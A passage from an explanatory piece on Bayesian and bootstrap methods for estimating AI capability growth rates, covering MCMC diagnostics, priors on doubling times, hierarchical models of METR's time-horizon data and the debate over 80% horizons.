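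Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian models, runs NUTS, so researchers can write down a model without programming the sampler. Mukherjee and Vats (2026), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies*, point out that such software has also made it harder for users to understand what the algorithm does. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) uses Stan to estimate people's underlying ability at logic puzzles. Its run is typical, with four chains that each have 1,000 warm-up draws and 2,000 retained ones, for a total of 8,000 retained draws. Its 95% credible intervals run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the retained draws. For a growth rate, the researcher would take the same percentiles of the slope draws, and would take the reciprocal of each draw to get a doubling time.

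### Checking a run

A chain may look stable because it is stuck in one part of the posterior, so researchers run several chains from different starting points and check whether they agree. The usual measure of agreement is R-hat, which divides the standard deviation of all the draws combined by the typical standard deviation within a chain. If the chains have settled on the same distribution, R-hat is close to 1.

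*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least four chains and an R-hat below 1.01. The older limit of 1.1 is much looser. If three of four long chains agree and the fourth is shifted by one posterior standard deviation, R-hat is only about 1.1. For R-hat to stay below 1.01, the shift has to be less than about 0.3 standard deviations.

The traditional R-hat can also miss a chain with the right average but too little spread. Such a chain under-samples the tails, which matters for interval estimates. When Vehtari and colleagues gave one of four chains a third of the variance of the others, the traditional R-hat stayed well below 1.1 in all 1,000 simulations. Their version detects the difference because it replaces the draws with ranks and also compares how far each chain's draws lie from the median.

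Successive draws usually resemble each other, so 8,000 draws contain less information than 8,000 independent ones. The effective sample size is

N / (1 + 2 × the sum of the autocorrelations)

where N is the number of draws, and the autocorrelations are the correlations between draws one step apart, two steps apart and so on. If these are 0.9, 0.9², 0.9³ and onwards, they add up to 9, and 8,000 draws are worth 8,000/19 = 421 independent ones. This just exceeds the minimum of 400 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. They also advise checking the tails separately, because a chain can cover the middle of the posterior well and its extremes badly.

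Another warning sign in HMC is a divergent transition, which occurs when the posterior curves too sharply for the step size and the calculated path departs sharply from the true one. The chain may then miss part of the posterior. According to Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems*, even a few divergences are unsafe to ignore if the results need to be completely reliable, but if there are only a few and the other checks are good, the posterior is often good enough to continue working with.

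Divergences are common in hierarchical models. For example, if the estimated spread of task difficulties is close to zero, all the difficulties must lie close together, and the posterior narrows like the neck of a funnel. Smaller steps sometimes help. If they don't, researchers can rewrite each difficulty as an average plus the spread times a standardized deviation, which often removes the narrow neck.

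#### Simulation error and posterior uncertainty

An MCMC interval is approximate, and its error shrinks as the chains get longer. The simulation error of the average slope is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size. In the five-model example, which has a t-shaped posterior, this is 0.0025/√400 = 0.000125 doublings a day, or 1.5% of the slope.

The ends of the interval are harder to estimate because few draws fall near them. With 400 effective draws, a typical simulation error would move the upper limit on the doubling time from 257 days to between 223 and 303 days. With 10,000 effective draws, the range would be 250 to 265 days. So 400 effective draws are enough to check the chains but too few to report this limit to the nearest day.

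As with the bootstrap, more draws do not narrow the interval itself. That would require more or better data, or a more restrictive prior.

### Checking the model

A run can pass all these tests and still give a misleading interval, because the tests only check whether the algorithm sampled the posterior correctly. Researchers test the model itself with posterior predictive checks. They draw a set of parameters from the posterior, simulate a dataset with those parameters, and repeat this many times. If the real data look unusual among the simulated datasets, the model is missing something.

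In the five-model example, Claude Opus 4 came out 36 days after o3 but had a shorter horizon. If the slope and scatter are fixed at their fitted values, the trend predicts a gain of 0.305 doublings over 36 days, and the difference between two models' errors has a standard deviation of 0.436 doublings. A model released 36 days after another would therefore have a shorter horizon about 24% of the time, so this reversal isn't evidence against the statistical model. A full posterior predictive check would repeat the calculation with the slope and scatter from each posterior draw.

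Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked how often an AI in METR's data either succeeded or failed on every attempt at the same task. This happened in 83% of the sets of attempts, but a statistical model that treats attempts as independent predicted about 60%. (They used a single set of fitted values instead of posterior draws, but the logic is the same.) Repeated attempts therefore provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the correlation between attempts were 0.5, eight attempts would provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a model that treated all eight as independent would give intervals that are too narrow. Nguyen and Fithian add a parameter for this correlation.

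### Estimating difficulty, ability and the trend together

Most estimates of AI progress, including those of METR and Ho and colleagues, are made by first estimating a horizon or score for each AI model and then fitting a trend to the results. If the trend fit treats each horizon or score as exact, the uncertainty in those estimates contributes to the uncertainty in the slope only through extra scatter around the line.

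A joint hierarchical model combines the stages. In a simple version for METR's data:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

difficulty = c + d·log₂(human time) + task deviation

ability = a + b·date + model deviation

The task deviations allow some ten-minute tasks to be harder than others, and the model deviations are the scatter of AI models around the trend. Each group of deviations has its own distribution, whose spread is also unknown. The researcher gives the sampler every recorded success and failure, and each posterior draw contains a complete set of difficulties, abilities and trend parameters. The growth rate of the horizon in that draw is b/d, because a doubling of human time raises the difficulty by d. The interval for the growth rate therefore includes uncertainty about both the abilities and how quickly tasks get harder with length.

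A joint model also estimates from the data how much of the error the AI models share, whereas the earlier calculation from METR's horizon intervals required an assumption about it. Each task has a single difficulty that applies to every AI model, so a draw that makes a task harder affects the estimated abilities of all the models that attempted it.

Joint models also give more weight to better-measured points. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the capability of several hundred AI models, with a posterior standard error of 0.197 for 2024 releases and 0.097 for 2026 releases. Much of the variation in these errors reflects how many benchmark scores each AI model has. If measurement error were the only source of scatter, a typical 2026 release should count about four times as much as one from 2024. If releases also scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the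 same scale, it should count only 1.3 times as much. A joint model estimates that scatter and sets the weights accordingly.

The trend also affects the individual estimates. Suppose a new AI model's results alone give an estimated log₂ horizon of 9.0, with a standard error of 0.6, while the trend predicts 8.5, with a scatter of 0.3. Weighting each figure by the inverse square of its standard error or scatter gives 8.6, which lowers the estimated horizon from 512 minutes to 388. This reduces noise if the trend has the right shape, but it can hide a real departure from the trend. Epoch's capability index avoids this problem by leaving out release dates.

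A credible interval from a joint model still depends on the model's equations. Nguyen and Fithian also estimate difficulties and abilities together without release dates, but they let difficulty rise along a flexible curve with the time a task takes humans. They find that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The curve predicts results on held-out tasks better than a straight line does, and it moves some AI models' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals don't account for uncertainty about the curve's shape because METR's model assumes a straight line.

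*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits a joint model with a time trend in Stan. This model also treats the human time for each task as known, which makes its intervals too narrow, according to the source. Including the uncertainty in those times would require another level in the model, with the individual human attempts as data.

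## Choosing a prior for a growth rate

The Bayesian interval for the five-model example matched the classical one because the prior on the slope was flat. A prior that favours some slopes over others moves the interval, and the shift can be large with only five data points.

### Three priors on the same five models

Suppose a researcher expects time horizons to double about every 207 days, as Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2025. This is a growth rate of 1/207 = 0.00483 doublings a day. A normal prior centred on this rate also needs a standard deviation, which expresses how far the true rate might plausibly be from the centre.

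As in the Metropolis example, treat the standard error of the slope as known, which makes the likelihood a normal curve. The posterior is then proportional to

e^(−(b − b̂)²/2s²) × e^(−(b − m)²/2τ²)

where b̂ = 0.00848 is the slope from the data, s = 0.00144 is its standard error, m = 0.00483 is the centre of the prior and τ is the prior's standard deviation. Multiplying the two terms adds their exponents. Each exponent is a quadratic in b, so the sum is too, and the posterior is another normal curve. Completing the square gives its centre and standard deviation:

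centre = (b̂/s² + m/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

standard deviation = 1/√(1/s² + 1/τ²)

The posterior's centre is an average of the data's slope and the prior's, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. With τ = 0.002, the data have a precision of about 480,000 and the prior 250,000, so the data get 66% of the weight. The centre is 0.66 × 0.00848 + 0.34 × 0.00483 = 0.0072 doublings a day, or a doubling time of 138 days.

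| Prior standard deviation | Weight on the data | Doubling time | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 119 days | 89 to 178 days |
| 0.002 | 66% | 138 days | 105 to 203 days |
| 0.0005 | 11% | 191 days | 163 to 233 days |

Rounding the inputs can change these figures by a day. The first prior barely affects the estimate, since a flat prior would give 118 days with an interval of 88 to 177. The last prior almost entirely determines the result, and its interval excludes the 118 days estimated from the five models alone. Measured in growth rates, that interval is also the narrowest of the three, although all three use the same observations.

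If the researcher estimates the scatter instead of treating it as known, the middle prior gives a median of about 143 days, with an interval of 106 to 290 days. The slow end moves from 203 to 290 days because the t-distribution's thicker tails rule out slow growth less firmly.

### Using the same models twice

The 207-day figure comes partly from the same data, because Kwa and colleagues' estimate includes two of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Combining the two sources in a posterior counts these models twice, which makes the interval too narrow. To avoid this, the researcher could refit the long-run trend to models released before 24 February 2025, the first date in the example. Even then, the old and new horizons would be measured on mostly the same tasks.

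The standard deviation needs as much care as the centre. Kwa and colleagues' interval of 166 to 240 days corresponds to growth rates between 0.00417 and 0.00602, which is about what a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.0005, the tightest prior in the table, would give. But that interval describes the average rate over six years, and the prior has to describe the rate in 2025. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, and anyone who takes that possibility seriously needs a standard deviation well above 0.0005.

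Forecasters make the same judgement informally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster started from the long-run rate of a little less than two doublings a year, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth might have been faster, so the forecaster raised the median guess to 24 hours. As the title indicates, that guess was too low. The longest measured horizon at the time of the forecast was about five hours, and in February 2026 METR added an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that was already 12 hours.

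### Flat on which scale?

Choosing a flat prior does not avoid such judgements, because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another.

A flat prior on the doubling time favours slow growth. It gives the same probability to the range from 100 to 101 days as to the range from 200 to 201, but the second range is only a quarter as wide when converted to growth rates, so the probability density there is four times as high. In general, this prior is proportional to 1/b² in the growth rate b. A flat prior on the growth factor per year favours fast growth. When the scatter is known, it shortens the estimated doubling time from 118 days to 111.

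The flat prior on the doubling time has a worse problem. It gives no valid posterior unless the researcher sets an upper limit on the doubling time. As the doubling time increases, the line flattens towards zero growth, and the likelihood approaches a small positive value instead of zero. The likelihood summed over all doubling times is therefore infinite, and no rescaling can make the probabilities add up to 1.

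A flat prior on the logarithm of the growth rate is a compromise between a flat prior on the rate and a flat prior on the doubling time. It gives a rate between 0.004 and 0.008 the same probability as one between 0.008 and 0.016. It is also flat in the logarithm of the doubling time, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between the rate and the doubling time. However, it rules out shrinking horizons. It also needs a lower limit on the rate, because its integral grows without bound as the rate approaches zero, though much more slowly than that of a flat prior on the doubling time.

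The table gives the upper end of the 95% interval for the five-model doubling time under each prior.

| Prior flat in | Scatter known | Scatter estimated, limit of 1,000 days | Scatter estimated, limit of 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 177 days | 231 days | 237 days |
| Logarithm of the rate | 187 days | about 410 days | about 1,700 days |
| Doubling time | 201 days | about 830 days | about 9,500 days |

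If the scatter is known, the likelihood at zero growth is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its peak, so under a flat prior on the doubling time, even an upper limit of a million days would make no visible difference. If the scatter is estimated, the likelihood at zero growth is 1/158 of its peak. With the same flat prior and a limit of 10,000 days, nearly half the posterior probability is then on doubling times above 1,000 days, so the result depends largely on a limit the researcher may have picked without much thought.

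For a short series, a flat prior on the growth rate is the safest of the three defaults. It gives a valid posterior without any limit.

### Penalties as hidden priors

Many researchers who don't call their work Bayesian still use priors, in the form of penalties. A penalised fit maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty such as λβ², where β is the parameter being estimated. The logarithm of a normal prior on β with mean zero and standard deviation τ is −β²/(2τ²) plus a constant, so if λ = 1/(2τ²), the penalised estimate is the peak of the posterior under that prior. Programmers often add such a penalty to keep a fit stable, and some software applies one by default.

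Until March 2026, METR used one when fitting each AI model's success curve. For a curve with slope β, the old fit maximized

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C = 10. Dividing by C gives a penalty of β²/10, which corresponds to a normal prior on β with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(10/2), or about 2.2, if the weighted sum is read as an ordinary log-likelihood. A slope of zero would mean that an AI model is as likely to complete a ten-hour task as a ten-second one. Nobody believes this, and METR described the penalty as a mistake.

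Pulling β towards zero makes the success curve shallower, which raises the estimated 50% horizon of strong AI models and lowers that of weak ones. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at longer tasks. In METR's formula, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon stays the same and β falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the 50% horizon rises from 7.2 to 10.1 times the 80% horizon, an increase of 39%. For a weak model, which fails most tasks, a shallower curve reaches 50% at shorter tasks.

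Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. METR's code still includes the term for convenience, but with C set to 100,000, which makes it negligible. The penalty tended to raise strong models' horizons and lower weak ones', so it would also have made the growth trend look too steep. The prior on one parameter had biased the estimate of another, and no interval for the trend reflected this. Kwa and colleagues had varied the penalty's strength between 0.01 and 0.2 in a sensitivity analysis, but the analysis didn't include a fit without the penalty.

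The problem was where the prior was centred. METR also tried pulling each AI model's slope towards the average slope, and predictions for held-out tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger. In the limit, every AI model has the same slope, which is equivalent to a prior with no width. This version predicted held-out task families better than any other curve METR compared. In Nguyen and Fithian's own checks, the shared slope also beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. By METR's figures, sharing the slope lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8.

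The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index also uses a penalty. Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares with an L2 penalty (a penalty on squared parameters) at a default strength of 0.1. This affects parameters with little data most, so the estimate for a new AI model with four benchmark scores, the minimum in their dataset, would move more than the estimate for one with 20. The effect of the penalty also depends on the units. Ho and colleagues set their scale by fixing the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 1. If they had fixed a different benchmark, all the capabilities might be twice as large, and the same 0.1 would be a stronger penalty. The index therefore already includes a prior that few readers of the chart will know about, though this doesn't mean that the index is badly off.

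### Are priors too subjective?

Critics usually object that a prior lets researchers put their opinions into the result. Two people with the same five models can report 119 days and 191 days, and a reader has no obvious way to tell which is right. Researchers may also be tempted to try several priors and publish the one that gives the most convenient answer.

The standard reply is that other methods involve such choices too. METR chose to resample tasks, and Epoch AI chose to resample models. The choice of starting year matters even more. METR's doubling times of 196.5 days for the whole series and 88.6 days for models since 2024 are further apart than the two extreme priors above. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses a later version of METR's results, gives about 188 days for all years and 129 since 2023, so a gap remains. Starting a series in 2024 gives every earlier model a weight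 of zero, which is a strong assumption about how much the past matters. A Bayesian could make a milder assumption by using the earlier trend as a prior with a large standard deviation.

The reply is correct but limited, because an arbitrary window does not make a prior less arbitrary, and a researcher who chooses both can go wrong in two ways. Still, the influence of a fixed prior shrinks as data accumulate. If the standard error in the example fell by half, the weight on the data under the middle prior would rise from 66% to 89%. A poor choice of window can keep affecting the slope no matter how many models there are. If the researcher has published the prior, readers can also replace it and rerun the analysis.

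### Checking a prior before and after

A prior predictive check shows what data the prior would lead one to expect, before any model is fitted. The researcher draws growth rates from the prior, converts each to familiar units and looks for absurd results. A growth rate of 0.01 doublings a day is hard to judge, but most people have some sense of whether horizons could grow 500-fold in a year.

| Prior standard deviation | Change in horizon over a year (95% prior range) | Chance of a five-model slope as high as the real one | Posterior probability of doubling in under 120 days |
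|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | falls to 1/42, to grows 480-fold | 36% | 52% |
| 0.002 | grows 1.3-fold to 9.1-fold | 7% | 17% |
| 0.0005 | grows 2.6-fold to 4.3-fold | 0.8% | almost zero |

The widest prior fails this check because it doesn't describe what anyone believes. It gives a 31% probability to horizons that shrink over time, and it allows growth rates that no one has seen. It does little harm here because the data outweigh it, but in a model with many parameters and little data on each, several such priors can produce nonsensical results.

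The third column uses the observed slope. If the prior with a standard deviation of 0.0005 were right, a five-model slope of 0.00848 or more would occur less than 1% of the time. The prior and the data conflict, and the weighted average of 191 days obscures this because it falls between them, at a value neither supports very well. A researcher who gets such a result should find out why the two disagree before reporting any interval.

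The last column is an example of a sensitivity table, which repeats the analysis under several reasonable priors and reports the quantity that readers care about. Here the claim "horizons double in under four months" goes from a coin toss to nearly impossible, so the five models can't settle it. The centre should vary too. With a standard deviation of 0.002 and a centre at METR's 88.6 days instead of 207, the estimate is 106 days, with an interval of 85 to 140. (This is a test of sensitivity only, since the 88.6-day figure draws on some of the same models.)

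Researchers often don't check how sensitive their results are to the prior. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits Bayesian models to METR's data in Stan with priors chosen entirely by AI coding assistants, and omits a sensitivity analysis on the grounds that there is a lot of data. That reasoning is probably fair for the growth rate under a straight-line trend, where the doubling time is 4.3 months with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. It is weak for the shape of the curve, or for the autocorrelation of the residuals in a short series, where the data may provide little information. The same source suggests a simple way to spot such cases by comparing each parameter's posterior with its prior. In its fit of a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, the posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior.

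Sensitivity to the prior matters even more in simulations that draw a growth rate from an assumed distribution and never update it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, with no growth in computing power or human staff. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations overall, but in 0% of the fifth with the slowest growth in efficiency (research output per unit of compute) and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% depends heavily on how the distribution weights them. Tadepalli therefore treats the sensitivity to this rate as the main finding.

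### Evidence for a prior on compute growth

An informative prior suits training compute better than time horizons, because compute has physical and financial causes that researchers can measure separately. Compute for the largest training runs grows with spending on chips, the computation each dollar buys, the length of the runs, and the share of a developer's chips they use. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates of these factors sum to the growth rate of compute.

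Suppose, using made-up figures, that a researcher expects spending to grow by 1 doubling a year, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and computation per dollar to grow by 0.5 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The researcher expects the length and share of the largest runs to stay the same on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the three errors are independent, the prior for compute growth is centred on 1.5 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.44. This is equivalent to growth of 2.8x a year, with a 95% range of 1.6x to 5.1x.

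Epoch AI's estimate of 4.17x a year from 63 models is 2.06 doublings a year, and its interval implies a standard error of about 0.12 doublings. When combined with the prior, the data would get 93% of the weight and the estimate would become 4.06x, so even a careful prior adds little to data from 63 models when estimating the past trend.

It could add much more to a forecast. Company budgets and chip orders provide evidence about whether anyone can pay for the next five years of growth, which a fitted slope does not. Chip output also limits training compute, because no training run can use more chips than manufacturers have made. These sources can also overlap with the compute data, because some of Epoch AI's compute estimates rely on chip counts.

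The alternative is to assume a single rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how well countries could verify limits on AI development, assumes that research capacity doubles every year. This is half the growth rate of installed compute on a log scale, so compute quadruples every year. That rate is close to Epoch AI's figure for training runs, but it applies to the total stock of computing capacity. Fixing the rate is equivalent to using a prior with a standard deviation of zero, so data on compute cannot change it.

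## Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals on the same data

In the five-model example, resampling with normally distributed errors and the posterior with a flat prior and a known scatter both gave a doubling time of 88 to 177 days. The bootstrap and Bayesian inference usually give similar intervals in large samples, so researchers can often choose whichever is more convenient, but a dozen AI models is a small sample. When analysts applied the two methods to METR's results, they got nearly the same growth rate, but their figures for the tasks that a leading model can do reliably differed by a factor of about eight.

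### Why the two often agree

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. This distribution is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value that makes the observed data most probable), and its standard deviation is the standard error of that estimate. The prior then has almost no effect, and a 95% credible interval has almost the same limits as a 95% confidence interval, so it contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

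The theorem has several conditions:

- There are many observations, and they are independent or only weakly dependent.
- The statistical model is correct, and the number of unknowns stays the same as the data grow.
- The likelihood changes smoothly with the unknowns, different values predict different data, and the true value is not at the edge of its possible range.
- The prior gives some probability to values near the true one.

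*Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* (Hjort, 2026) compares five methods, including exact Bayesian inference, Efron's bootstrap and the classical large-sample formula. For smooth quantities such as a slope, the methods become equivalent to first order as the sample grows, so the differences between their intervals shrink faster than the intervals themselves. Reading a bootstrap histogram as a posterior is formally a mistake, but Hjort argues that this reading "isn't so incorrect after all".

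### Bootstraps that produce a posterior

*The Bayesian Bootstrap* (Rubin, 1981) introduced a version of row resampling that gives a true posterior. The researcher gives each row a random weight instead of drawing whole rows. For five models, four random numbers between 0 and 1 cut that range into five pieces. The lengths of the pieces are the weights for a weighted least-squares fit. Repeating this thousands of times gives the posterior for the slope.

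The Bayesian bootstrap's weights are never exactly zero, so every draw includes every model, whereas about 10% of the ordinary resamples contained only one or two distinct models. But the weights vary less than the ordinary bootstrap's counts, with a standard deviation √(5/6) = 0.91 times as large with five models and 0.99 times as large with 63. The Bayesian bootstrap therefore does not widen intervals that are too narrow in small samples.

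It also assumes that the observed rows are the only possible ones and that only their probabilities are unknown. For the five models, this would mean that every frontier model has the same date and horizon as one of the five. Rubin warned that both the ordinary and the Bayesian bootstrap rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions", and that researchers should consider whether these are reasonable before using either method.

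*Bayesian inference and the parametric bootstrap* (Efron, 2012) weights parametric bootstrap draws so that they follow a more conventional posterior. Each draw's weight is the prior at its value times a conversion factor, which is the likelihood of that value divided by the density of bootstrap draws there.

For the five-model slope with a known scatter, the likelihood and the bootstrap density are the same normal curve, so the conversion factor is the same for every draw. A flat prior therefore gives all the draws equal weight, which is why the two intervals match exactly at 88 to 177 days. The earlier prior was centred on 207 days, with a standard deviation of 0.002 doublings per day. Under that prior, a draw at 207 days gets a weight of 1, one at 118 days gets 0.19 and one at 88 days gets 0.005. The weighted draws are centred on 138 days with a 95% interval of 105 to 203, the same as the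 formula gave.

This approach needs no Markov chain or convergence checks, because the draws are independent. It works badly if the posterior lies far from the centre of the bootstrap distribution. Under the prior just described, 10,000 bootstrap draws are equivalent to about 5,400 independent posterior draws. Under the tightest of the earlier priors, with a standard deviation of 0.0005, they are equivalent to only about 300.

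Efron also tried the method on the test scores of 22 students, whose marks in two subjects had a correlation of 0.498. With a standard uninformative prior, the 95% credible interval was 0.095 to 0.748, compared with an exact confidence interval of 0.093 to 0.741. Weighting the draws moved their average by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and this shift generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Efron warns that close agreement can be misleading, because the usual uninformative priors can give poor results when there are several unknowns.

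### What fails with a dozen AI models

Twelve points are too few for the bootstrap and Bayesian intervals to agree, even if the errors are independent and normal. With a flat prior, the Bayesian interval matches the t-interval, which extends 2.23 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The percentile interval from resampled residuals extends about 1.79 standard errors, so it is 20% narrower and contains the true slope about 90% of the time instead of 95%. An informative prior also moves the limits, as in the previous section's examples.

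The errors are unlikely to be independent. Developers build on their own earlier models and learn from their competitors, METR measures all its horizons on the same tasks, and a list of record-setters includes a model only if it beat the earlier ones. If errors persist from one release to the next, twelve models provide less information than twelve independent points. A bootstrap that resamples the models individually and a Bayesian model with independent errors would then both give intervals that are too narrow, even if the two intervals agreed closely.

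The growth rate depends on how the abilities of AI models change over time, so the relevant sample size is the number of models, about a dozen, even though METR has thousands of recorded attempts. More attempts would make the estimate of each model's ability more precise, but every new model adds another unknown ability.

The two methods can also disagree in large samples if the statistical model is wrong. Suppose that recent AI models scatter more widely around the trend than early ones. With enough AI models in the sample, row resampling would still give an interval of about the right width. A Bayesian analysis that assumes the same scatter at all dates would give an interval of the wrong width, no matter how many AI models the sample included.

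### Two doubling times from METR's tasks

METR and Jonas Moss both estimated a doubling time from the Time Horizon 1.1 results. In January, METR's two-stage method gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a hierarchical bootstrap interval of 107 to 161 days. Moss fitted a joint model in Stan in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Under a straight-line trend, the model gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days), with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months (113 to 155 days).

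Moss's statistical model is an item response model, a type developed for school and university exams. It has the same structure as the joint model described earlier, but it multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by the task's discrimination, which determines how sharply the task separates strong AI models from weak ones. In METR's curves, each AI model has one slope for all tasks. The curves also have no term for the task deviation, so a given AI model has the same predicted success rate on any two tasks that take people an hour.

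| | METR | Moss |
|---|---|---|
| AI models in the trend | 11 record-setters, up to Claude Opus 4.5 | All the 1.1 data, plus GPT-5.2 |
| Source of the interval | Redrawn tasks and attempts | Posterior for abilities, difficulties and trend |
| Doubling time | 131 days (107 to 161) | 131 days (113 to 155) |
| Growth per year | 6.9x (4.8x to 10.7x) | 6.9x (5.1x to 9.5x) |

The central estimates match so closely partly by luck. METR's January figure used a penalty, since removed, that made its trend too steep, so correcting it would probably lengthen the doubling time slightly. Moss also included a newer AI model and let AI coding assistants choose the priors.

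Nguyen and Fithian fitted their own item response model to METR's 228 tasks and rescaled the resulting abilities to the units of METR's chart. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to the log horizons from METR's shared-slope curve, although the new model let difficulty rise unevenly with human time. If both approaches put the AI models in nearly the same positions, a line through them will have nearly the same slope, which is a better reason for the two to be similar.

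Measured in doublings per year, Moss's interval is 22% narrower than METR's. This doesn't make it more accurate, because the intervals describe different things. METR's interval indicates how much the slope would vary with different tasks but the same AI models. Moss's describes the underlying trend and includes uncertainty from how AI models scatter around it. That should make it wider, but the extra AI models and treating the human times as exact both narrow it. METR's interval may also be too wide, if METR drew tasks separately for each AI model.

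The scatter of releases around the trend line alone gives an interval about as wide as METR's. METR also lists new horizons for two versions of GPT-4, 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. A least-squares line through these two and the five models in the running example has a slope of 0.00725 doublings a day, with a standard error of 0.00067. This gives a doubling time of 138 days, with a 95% t-interval of 111 to 181 days on five degrees of freedom. Some of this scatter is measurement noise that METR's bootstrap already covers, so the two uncertainties can't simply be added, but METR's interval still leaves out a source of variation that is too large to ignore.

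#### Separating the method from the model

METR and Moss differ in both the statistical model and the method of inference, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of Bayesian inference. Joint estimation is also possible without Bayesian methods. Nguyen and Fithian estimated their item response model by maximum likelihood, averaging over the possible difficulty of each task, and set no priors on the abilities or the difficulty curve. A researcher could compute a bootstrap interval for such a model by resampling task families and refitting it.

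Longjohn and colleagues compare the two methods more cleanly, though not on a trend. They estimated the average accuracy of 16 image models over 19 tasks, using simulated answers that matched the published scores. Both methods estimated 68.0% for the top model, with an 83.4% interval of 67.8% to 68.1% from the bootstrap and 67.7% to 68.2% from the Bayesian hierarchical model. They chose 83.4% so that two intervals that just touch correspond roughly to a significant difference at the 5% level. For the gap between the top two models, the Bayesian interval was about a third wider, but both intervals included zero.

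Longjohn and colleagues also give an example in which the methods disagree because of the prior. Model B is truly better than model A on one task with 200 questions, and equally good on two much larger tasks. The bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, while the Bayesian one excludes it, which they present as an advantage of prior knowledge. However, their priors carry as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task and are centred on 52.5% accuracy for B and 50% for A. With equally strong priors centred on 50% for both models, the interval would include zero, running from about −1.0 to +0.7 percentage points.

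### The dispute over 80% horizons

METR also reports 80% horizons, the length of task that an AI model completes four times out of five. For the last model on Moss's original chart, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes. Moss estimated about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, and about 5 minutes for a random task of that length.

The two figures differ because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task (a log-odds of 1.39). Its chance is 97% on a task that is 2 log-odds units easier and 35% on one that is 2 units harder, so its average over the three tasks is 71%. The hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it, because success can rise by at most 20 points from 80% but can fall by up to 80. The model therefore averages 80% only on shorter tasks. At 50% the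 two effects cancel, so the two horizons are equal.

In Moss's fit, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. Another item response analysis, *BRIDGE* (2026), supports a spread of roughly this size. In that analysis, the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variance in the difficulty of METR's tasks. If the tasks were spread evenly, on a log scale, from one second to 20 hours, the other 19% would correspond to a factor of about 4.8.

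But this spread alone is too small to explain the 22-fold gap between 5 and 110 minutes. If the deviations are normal and every task has the same discrimination, the gap can be at most a factor of 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7. The rest may come from variation in discrimination. On a task with low discrimination, even a very capable AI model succeeds not much more than 50% of the time, which also lowers the average.

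#### Replies from METR

Moss originally wrote that METR computes roughly the typical horizon and therefore overstates what AI models can do at 80% reliability by about a factor of ten. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task version. METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length and has no estimate of the average difficulty at that length. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed with Kwa and argued that the shape of METR's curves already reflects the variation in difficulty. Moss accepted that METR's figure is not the typical horizon, but doubted that it could be the random-task version unless METR explicitly averages over the task deviations.

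Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument. Nguyen and Fithian define an AI model's success curve as its average success rate over tasks of a given length, and one can estimate that average without first estimating each task's difficulty. METR's curve could still have the wrong shape, but its 80% horizon would then be a poor estimate of the random-task horizon, not an estimate of a different quantity.

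The logistic curve does seem to have the wrong shape for short tasks, making METR's 80% horizons too low. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures strongly influence a logistic fit. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood as much as ten failures on tasks predicted at 50%. Making the whole curve shallower reduces this penalty. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry tested the effect by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

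Barry had also built a Bayesian version of METR's model. It used the random-task definition, as Moss recommends, but its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's, whereas Moss's were far below METR's. Most of Barry's values were within METR's uncertainty ranges. His 50% horizons were also often somewhat higher than METR's, which he attributed partly to how he selected the data.

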